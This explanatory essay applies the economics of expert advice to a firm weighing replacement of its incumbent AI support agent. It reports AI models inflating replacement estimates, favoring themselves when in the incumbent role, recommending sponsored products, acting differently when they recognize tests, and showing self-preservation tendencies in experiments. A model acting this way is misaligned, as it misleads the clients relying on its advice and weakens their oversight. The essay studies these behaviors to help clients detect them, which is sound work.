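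Suppose a model recommends staying with the incumbent in 7 of 10 sessions when it is the incumbent and in 3 of 10 when it is the candidate. If the role had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. With 28 of 40 and 12 of 40, the proportions are the same, but such a difference would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Forty sessions per role are inexpensive to run with an AI system, whereas a human consultant would remember the first session, which could influence later answers.

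A client that uses another model to score the answers should read a sample itself. *Just Ask for a Table* initially used a scoring model that ran out of space before it reached a verdict. The study's program reported that 4.7% of answers recommended the sponsored product, although earlier results implied about 65%.

Repetition reduces random error but leaves bias untouched. The average of a thousand inflated estimates is still inflated.

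### Requesting a table first

*Just Ask for a Table* removed sponsored recommendations with a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model acts as a travel assistant whose instructions name three sponsoring airlines. A user flying to Mumbai can choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one with a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

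Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user requested the table, the average fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero.

The table probably works by putting the two prices side by side, which makes recommending the more expensive flight look absurd. But those prices came from the prompt, whereas in a report on replacement the incumbent estimates the most important number itself. An inflated estimate looks as neat in a table as an accurate one. The request will help most if the client fills in the costs from its own records or from suppliers' quotes.

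### Measuring what the wording does

A report can steer its readers through emphasis even if every fact in it is correct. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect for travel agents that earn commissions. One AI model wrote sales messages for travel packages, with instructions that took commissions into account. Another model played the traveller and read either the sales message or a plain list of facts about the same package. A fixed rule then converted the traveller's impressions into a decision to accept or reject the package.

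Across 143 pairs, the sales message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 travellers than the plain list. With a different model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 per 100, which was not statistically significant. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave a significant difference of 3.0 per 100. The travellers were all simulated, and Liu chose ones close to the borderline between accepting and rejecting, so the figures do not predict how many real customers would change their minds.

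A client could copy the design by giving some of its managers the incumbent's report and others a bare list of the same facts. If those who read the report are more inclined to keep the incumbent, its wording is influencing them. This test would not detect an inflated estimate that appears in both versions.

### Demanding an itemized estimate

An AI system can itemize its estimate, as a human expert can, and cite the records behind every line with little effort. The client can ask for each procedure and connection that someone would have to rebuild, the hours and hourly rate, and the record that supports each figure. The client can also ask for these components separately, without mentioning replacement. An incumbent that is asked only which procedures ran last year has less reason to bias its answer, and the client can add up the costs itself.

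The table breaks the support company's $360,000 estimate into invented items.

| Item | Incumbent's estimate | What the company can check in advance | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding 120 procedures | $120,000 | Only 40 ran in the past year | $40,000 |
| Reconnecting order and billing systems | $40,000 | A contractor quotes $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Retraining staff | $20,000 | Little | $10,000 |
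| Weeks of worse service | $60,000 | Little without a trial | $20,000 |
| "Operational risk" | $120,000 | No record supports it | Nothing |
| Total | $360,000 | | $90,000 |

Checking the first two lines reduces the estimate to $260,000, still above the company's limit. The decision now depends on the "operational risk" line. Some allowance for surprises is reasonable, but cutting this line by 37% would be enough to bring the move within the limit. A large, vague item with no record to support it is a typical sign of an inflated estimate. The company can also request the same breakdown from the model in the candidate's role and see which lines shrink.

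Under cheap talk, an exact figure is no more credible than a rough one. Itemizing the figure helps because the client can check individual lines against evidence, but it does not reveal what the incumbent left out. The list may omit the costs of staying with the incumbent, or the fact that the candidate already includes a feature the company expects to rebuild. A model can also invent plausible items to support almost any total.

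### Running both systems side by side

A trial on the client's own tasks does not depend on the incumbent's advice. The support company could send a random tenth of its new conversations to the candidate for a month, then compare those 2,000 conversations with 2,000 random ones that the incumbent handled. It would use its own measure, such as whether the customer came back with the same problem within a week. If it did not want customers to deal with an untested agent, the candidate could draft answers without sending them, and staff could grade them alongside the incumbent's without knowing which system wrote each one. That would test the quality of the answers but not whether they solved customers' problems.

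If the incumbent resolved 60% of its conversations and the candidate 75%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points. Even 200 conversations per system, with a margin of about 9 points, would be enough to detect that 15-point lead. A 2-point lead would be much harder to detect, because the company would need roughly 4,600 conversations per system just to bring the margin down to 2 points. But a mistake about such a small lead would do the company little harm.

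Using random new conversations avoids testing the candidate only on problems the incumbent has already solved. The trial can still favor the incumbent, because the company may have spent two years adapting its help articles and instructions to that system, and regular customers may have learned which phrases it understands. The candidate therefore needs a comparable amount of set-up work before the trial. The trial could also favor the candidate if its vendor gives a prospective client more attention than existing ones. Whoever tunes the candidate should not see the conversations that will decide the result.

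### Moving one small unit first

A side-by-side trial measures quality, while a partial migration measures cost. Suppose the support company's procedures fall into 12 groups of similar difficulty, such as refunds and deliveries. Moving the first group costs $13,000, including a billing connection that all the groups will share, and moving the second costs $7,000. The shared work therefore cost about $6,000, and the whole migration should cost

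$6,000 + 12 × $7,000 = $90,000.

The company has spent $20,000 so far. The total would exceed its $216,000 limit only if the other ten groups cost more than $19,600 each on average. The company can therefore reject the incumbent's $360,000 estimate without knowing the exact cost.

This calculation is reliable only if the groups are well chosen. A team that wants the project to succeed may pick the easiest ones, so the company should choose at random or include one it expects to be difficult. Staff will also get faster with practice, which makes early groups look expensive. The company has to pay for and supervise two systems during the pilot.

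A pilot can be worth much more than $20,000. In the earlier switching example, honest advice raised the client's average gain by $180,000 compared with no advice. A partial migration that reliably distinguished cheap migrations from expensive ones would be worth the same amount, before subtracting its own cost.

### Recognized tests and consistent errors

A role swap is an unusual request, so the model may recognize it as a test and behave differently, and the vendor might notice it in its logs. OpenAI instructs its models to act as if their actions had real effects even when they are probably being evaluated, but the models may not fully meet this aim either. The client can make its tests less obvious by using real records, wording the question like an ordinary request and spreading the sessions over several weeks.

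If a model gives more careful advice when a question looks like a test, the client should also present its real question as a test and use the answer. The client takes a risk if it tests the model once and then trusts what the model writes in ordinary conversations or after a vendor update.

Consistent errors are harder to deal with. Suppose the incumbent's training data describes the candidate as it was two years ago, before it could process refunds. The model will undervalue the candidate in every role, and hiding the name will not help if the brief contains the same outdated description. Role swaps, hidden names and repetition all compare the model's answers with one another, so they cannot expose an error that the answers share. An itemized estimate might expose the error if the client checks the line that contains it.

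Trials can expose such errors, but they take engineering time, and the support company consulted its incumbent partly because it had no engineer to spare. If the company has time for only one small trial, it should measure whichever uncertain item could change the decision.

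## Separate advisers and second opinions

A client with no engineer to run a trial can hand the whole assessment to a separate adviser, or hear the incumbent first and then get a second opinion. Both remedies have a mixed record with human experts. They are much cheaper when the adviser is an AI model, but a second model may repeat the incumbent's mistakes, especially if it reads the same records.

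### Separating diagnosis from treatment

An expert who cannot profit from the treatment has no financial reason to misreport the diagnosis. Darby and Karni discussed separating diagnosis from treatment in 1973, and many countries do this by having doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacies sell them. Separation gives up economies of scope, the savings from having one expert do both jobs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that these savings are small for drugs but large in surgery and car repair, where separation may only replace one kind of waste with another. For example, a second mechanic has to open the gearbox again, while a pharmacist needs only the prescription.

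For an AI system, the savings are probably closer to the pharmacist's. The support company has about 480,000 conversations from the past two years, far more than a human consultant could read. At 1,000 tokens each and an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, another language model could read them all for less than $1,000. The company would still have to export the records and check that it is allowed to share its customers' data.

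Evidence from medicine shows that separating advice from sales can change what experts recommend. Chou, Yip and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of separating drug prescribing and dispensing on provider behaviour*, studied a Taiwanese reform that began in 1997. Drug spending per visit fell by 12% to 36% at clinics without their own pharmacist, but the reform had little effect at clinics that employed one, which the rules allowed. A vendor could similarly offer separation in name only by sending the client to a "partner" for an independent assessment.

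In a 2007 study of American heart patients, Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler found that care cost more, without better results on average, when the cardiologist who diagnosed a patient could also perform an angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries.

Separation helped less in a laboratory market that Greiner and colleagues ran with participants playing doctors and patients. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that having one doctor diagnose and another treat reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. The 5% rise in efficiency was not statistically significant. An incumbent's most likely fault is undertreatment, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that separation alone would correct it.

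A separate adviser may also do careless work, because it loses nothing if its recommendation is wrong. Bester and Dahm showed in 2018 that a client can solve this problem by tying the pay of both the adviser and the firm that does the work to the result the client reports. Suppose a consultant recommends a patch and another firm carries it out. If the client reports that the patch worked, the consultant earns $30,000 and the other firm earns $10,000. The amounts are swapped if the client reports failure. The client pays $40,000 either way, so it has no reason to lie about the result, and the consultant earns $20,000 less if its recommendation was wrong.

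This contract works only if the client can recognize failure, which is hard when the patched agent still works but a rival would do better. The client would have to write a performance target into the contract, and would need advice on what target to set.

Specialization is another form of separation. In Asher Wolinsky's 1993 model, some experts treat only small problems and send every other client away. They gain nothing by exaggerating a problem, but clients with large problems must pay for two diagnoses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that Wolinsky assumes repeating a diagnosis wastes little. In Emons's models, by contrast, the client stays with the expert who made the diagnosis. The incumbent's vendor resembles Wolinsky's specialist in small problems because it sells patches but not the replacement. But Wolinsky's experts must solve any problem they accept, while nothing forces a vendor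 to turn away a client whose problem a patch will not solve.

### Rules for contractors and auditors

Governments face a very similar problem when they pay a contractor to assess its own work or a rival's. Section 9.505-3 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, has long barred contractors from evaluating their own offers or a competitor's unless safeguards protect their objectivity. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, so the section's wording may have changed.

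Procurement lawyers distinguish three kinds of organizational conflict of interest, and an incumbent AI system can have all of them:

- Impaired objectivity means that the contractor's other interests could distort its judgment, as when the incumbent compares itself with the candidate.
- Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract it could win. An incumbent that drafts the client's list of requirements could describe its own features.
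- Unequal access to information gives a contractor an unfair advantage over its rivals. A manager who pastes the candidate's confidential price into a chat with the incumbent may be passing it to the incumbent's vendor, depending on the contract.

A contractor can sometimes keep the work by giving it to a separate team that has no contact with the people who would profit. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a new session without the vendor's instructions or the client's earlier conversations. This removes the instructions' influence but leaves any bias from training.

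The rules for auditors are stricter because investors rely on the audit too. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from selling certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems, to a listed company it audits. An auditor that sold them would be checking its own work, and it might hesitate to offend a client that was also buying a larger service. A 2014 EU regulation limits an auditor's fees from permitted non-audit services to 70% of its average audit fees and generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years.

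A client could copy these limits by barring whoever advises it on replacement from the migration work and by changing advisers every few years. Neither measure helps if a manager who wants to keep the incumbent picks the adviser most likely to agree. Auditors have the same weakness, since the company they audit still pays them.

### How the chance of a second opinion affects experts

Second opinions can improve advice even when few clients ask for them, because experts don't know which clients will check. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky modelled this in 2003 for experts who can secretly skip the work of diagnosis. If every expert worked carefully, no client would pay for a second opinion, and experts would then have no reason to work carefully. At best, some experts are careful and some clients check. The market can also get stuck with careless experts and clients who have given up.

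Clients in this model search until two recommendations match. A match proves that both experts did the work, because there are infinitely many possible services and two guesses would never coincide. Advisers asked whether a migration is cheap or expensive have only two possible answers, so two careless ones can easily agree. A client learns more by asking each adviser which procedures would need rebuilding, because two advisers who had not examined the system would be unlikely to name the same 40 out of 120.

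Experts may respond by keeping their clients ignorant. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009) model experts who compete with discounters that sell treatments cheaply but don't diagnose. A client with an accurate diagnosis can take it to a discounter, so experts sometimes lie to stop clients from leaving. The incumbent's vendor has a similar reason to prefer a vague estimate, because a complete list of procedures and connections would give a rival most of the plan it needs to take over the account.

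### What happened when clients asked twice

Laboratory market experiments partly support the theory. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, found that letting clients buy a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. Lowering the search cost led clients to buy more second opinions but did not reduce overtreatment further. Efficiency improved only when the search cost was low, because otherwise clients spent too much on second opinions. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simplified version of Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model and found that second opinions led to more trade and more correct treatment.

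The results are worse outside the laboratory. For *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) damaged two memory modules in each of the desktop computers that undercover customers then took to 103 repair shops in four German cities. Every customer said that the computer would not start, and two groups also mentioned another shop's diagnosis.

| What the customer said about an earlier opinion | Computers repaired | Average price of a successful repair |
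|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | €189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem and called it irreparable | 79% | €242 |

The differences in repair rates were not statistically significant. Prices were about 20% higher on average when customers mentioned an earlier opinion, and clearly higher when that opinion was false. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops expected a customer on a second visit to accept whatever they offered. A customer who repeated a false diagnosis may also have seemed inexperienced.

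In the Zurich dentist study, too, mentioning a planned second opinion made almost no difference. Indian insurance agents did give better advice to customers who mentioned a poor recommendation from another agent, but merely having consulted someone else had no overall effect. The agents may have been trying to show they were more competent than their rival.

A client can consult a second adviser in two stages. It first asks for an estimate without revealing the incumbent's figure of $360,000, because the second adviser might adjust its own estimate towards that figure. After receiving the second adviser's answer, the client shows it the incumbent's itemized estimate and asks it to find any errors.

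These studies measured how a second shop or dentist behaves, but a second opinion can also change what the client does. In a US programme that let patients consult specialists, second opinions changed the diagnosis or treatment for more than 40% of participants (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015, *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*). These patients had sought a second opinion themselves, so they probably had more reason for doubt than most.

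Clients may also react too strongly to a second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. When the researchers always showed a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, people followed bad AI advice less often but also rejected more good advice. A manager who gets two conflicting reports may likewise ignore both, even if one is right.

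Some health systems encourage second opinions where they expect the most overtreatment. Germany has offered free ones since 2016 for operations that doctors are especially likely to recommend unnecessarily, such as spinal surgery. Some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who promise to get a second opinion before certain operations.

### An incumbent that knows about the second adviser

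Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* describes four experiments in which advisers who profited from biased advice gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2015) reports that they were 56% more likely to give biased advice, apparently because they felt less generous towards their clients and freer to act in their own interest.

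The bias grew when advisers knew that the second opinion was poor and shrank when they knew it was good and easy to get. A human consultant might therefore be more honest if the client named a respected reviewer. It is doubtful that this works on AI models, because in tests by Migliarini and colleagues, telling models that a competitor would also answer raised their self-preservation rates slightly, if at all. A client loses nothing by getting the incumbent's estimate before mentioning anyone else.

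### What a second opinion is worth

In the earlier switching example, the incumbent calls three in seven cheap migrations expensive. A client that hears "expensive" is equally likely to gain or lose $0.6 million by switching, so it stays and gains nothing. An honest second adviser would tell it whether its migration is actually cheap or expensive. Half of the warned clients would learn that their migration is cheap and gain $0.6 million by switching, so the second opinion is worth $0.3 million on average to a warned client.

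Only the 60% of clients that hear the warning need a second opinion. Averaged across all clients, honest second opinions are therefore worth 0.6 × $0.3 million = $0.18 million per client, which equals what the incumbent's bias cost them.

Now suppose that the second adviser repeats the incumbent's exaggeration with probability r. It still recognizes every expensive migration. Only a share 1 − r of the wrongly warned clients learn the truth, so the value falls to

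$0.3 million × (1 − r).

| Chance that the second adviser repeats the exaggeration (r) | Value of the second opinion | Chance that migration is cheap after two warnings | Value of an honest third opinion after two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 million | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.25 | $0.225 million | 20% | $0.12 million |
| 0.5 | $0.15 million | 33% | $0.2 million |
| 0.75 | $0.075 million | 43% | $0.26 million |
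| 1 | Nothing | 50% | $0.3 million |

A consultant who charges $30,000 is worth the fee as long as r is below 0.9. An AI model costs only a few hundred dollars, so the fee hardly matters, and the danger is that the client will treat a repeated error as confirmation. If r is 1, the client learns nothing from a second warning. A manager who did not know this might stop looking, although an honest adviser would still be worth $0.3 million.

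The calculation depends on how often the second adviser errs in the same cases as the incumbent, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy. Suppose the second adviser is another model that also labels three in seven cheap migrations as expensive. If its errors are unrelated to the incumbent's, r is 3/7 and its opinion is worth about $0.17 million. If it errs on the same migrations, r is 1 and its opinion is worth nothing.

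### Who could give the second opinion

Another model from the incumbent's vendor is usually the easiest to consult, since the client already has an account. But it is a poor choice for advice on replacing the incumbent, because the vendor still loses revenue if the client leaves and models tend to prefer successors from their own maker. It could still do limited jobs that staff can check, such as listing which procedures ran last month.

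The candidate has the opposite interest, because its vendor gains the account if the client switches. If it called every migration cheap, its opinion would be worth nothing to a warned client. If it called only a share s of the expensive migrations cheap and the rest expensive, its opinion would be worth $0.3 million × (1 − s). The client can rely on anything the candidate says against that interest, such as a warning that one of the billing connections will be hard to rebuild.

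The candidate's vendor can also offer to carry out the migration at a fixed price, which is better than an opinion. If it quoted $0.7 million in the switching example, the client would gain $0.3 million by switching, whatever the work cost. A vendor that mistook an expensive migration for a cheap one would lose $0.9 million, so it has a strong reason to look carefully before quoting. The fixed price works much like liability, except that the client doesn't have to prove anything in court. The client should check what the quote leaves out, particularly its own staff's time, and whether the vendor could recover a loss by raising its fees later.

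A model from a third vendor has no direct stake in either product, though its vendor might hope to win the account. The client can avoid this conflict by asking only about the two existing options. The model may still rate the incumbent too favorably, because models in the peer-preservation experiments tended to avoid giving assessments that would get another system, or a person, removed.

A human consultant may earn far more from carrying out a migration than from advising on it, and so may favour switching. Some consultants also receive commissions from vendors. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have modelled financial advisers in this position as brokers who weigh the client's needs against what product providers pay them. The client can ask about commissions and exclude the consultant from the later work, as the law does for auditors. It should also ask which AI models the consultant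 uses. If the consultant gives the client's files to the incumbent's underlying model and edits the result, the client may be paying more for the opinion it already has.

In-house staff have a reason to get the decision right because its consequences affect them, but their interests still differ. Whoever chose the incumbent may want to defend that choice, and the engineer who would do the migration may overstate the work. Support staff who dislike handling the agent's failures may be too keen on any replacement. The client can ask several of them separately, before the manager expresses a view.

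### Different models, same mistakes

A model from another vendor is less independent than it seems, because companies train their models on overlapping internet text and use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

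Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A client that picks the strongest available model as its second adviser may therefore get better answers overall, but that model may still make the same mistakes as the incumbent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. A second adviser that makes the same mistakes as the incumbent could therefore also overrate the incumbent's work. Both studies used short questions with known answers, so they do not provide a value of r for migration estimates. They also predate the current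 models, which may share more mistakes if the trend has continued.

A client can get a rough idea of r from its own past projects. It gives both models the original plans for, say, 30 finished software projects, without the final costs, and asks each what they would cost. r is roughly the share of projects overestimated by the incumbent that the second model also overestimates. If the incumbent overestimates 12 projects and the second model overestimates 9 of those, r is about 0.75. This number is uncertain with so few cases. The test would also miss a bias that appears only when the incumbent's own replacement is at stake, though an outside model has less reason to share that bias.

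Asking a person as well as a model probably reduces shared errors more than asking a second model, if the person works from different evidence. For example, a contractor who recently moved another company to the candidate system knows things that may not be in any model's training data.

### Advisers who read the incumbent's records

Advisers outside the company have to learn how the incumbent system works, and the system itself may have written much of what they read. It summarizes conversations, marks them as resolved and updates the descriptions of its procedures. Even unbiased advisers with no shared training can make the same mistake if they all start from these records.

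Most of the 120 procedures in the support company's documentation have gone unused for a year. A consultant, the candidate's vendor and a third vendor's model will all still repeat the incumbent's estimate of $120,000 if they allow $1,000 for each procedure. They would seem to confirm the figure independently, but in the switching example r would be close to 1 for each of them.

The wording of the records also matters. If the incumbent has described most procedures as "critical" or "fragile", a reader will probably budget for careful testing of each one. The incumbent may not have intended this, since it could have added the labels over two years of ordinary work, long before anyone considered replacing it.

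The client can reduce the problem by giving advisers records that the incumbent did not produce. Advisers can use the order system's own refund log to check whether the agent's refund procedure still runs. Complaints made by post or telephone reveal failures that the agent marked as resolved. Advisers should also get full transcripts of a random sample of conversations instead of summaries, and judge for themselves whether the customers got help.

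Some knowledge may exist only in the incumbent agent's memory, such as an instruction staff once gave it in a chat to waive delivery fees for a certain customer. An adviser would have to ask the incumbent about such exceptions, and could not easily tell whether the answer was complete. This problem is easiest to prevent before anyone is considering a replacement, by having a member of staff record the reason for each new procedure in a file outside the vendor's product.

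### Skills that fade

A client needs somebody who can judge the advisers' reports, but the incumbent may have taken over the work that taught staff to do so. Evidence from medicine suggests that such skills can fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

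Support staff could lose their judgment in a similar way. Once the agent answers all the routine questions, staff see only the hard ones it passes on. They may no longer know how long an ordinary refund query takes or what a good answer looks like, and new employees never learn. If they review a report that puts the incumbent's resolution rate at 75%, they can't check that figure against their own experience.

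The company could maintain the skill by sending a random 5% of conversations, or 1,000 a month, directly to staff. The incumbent would have resolved about 600 of these, saving $6 each, so this would cost about $3,600 a month. Doing it for one month in every quarter would cost $14,400 a year. The company could also use these conversations to test any candidate, because the incumbent would have neither handled nor labelled them.

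An employee could rebuild one procedure outside the vendor's product each year and record the hours it took, because answering customers does not teach anyone what a migration involves. One procedure is a small sample, but it gives the company a cost per procedure that did not come from an adviser.
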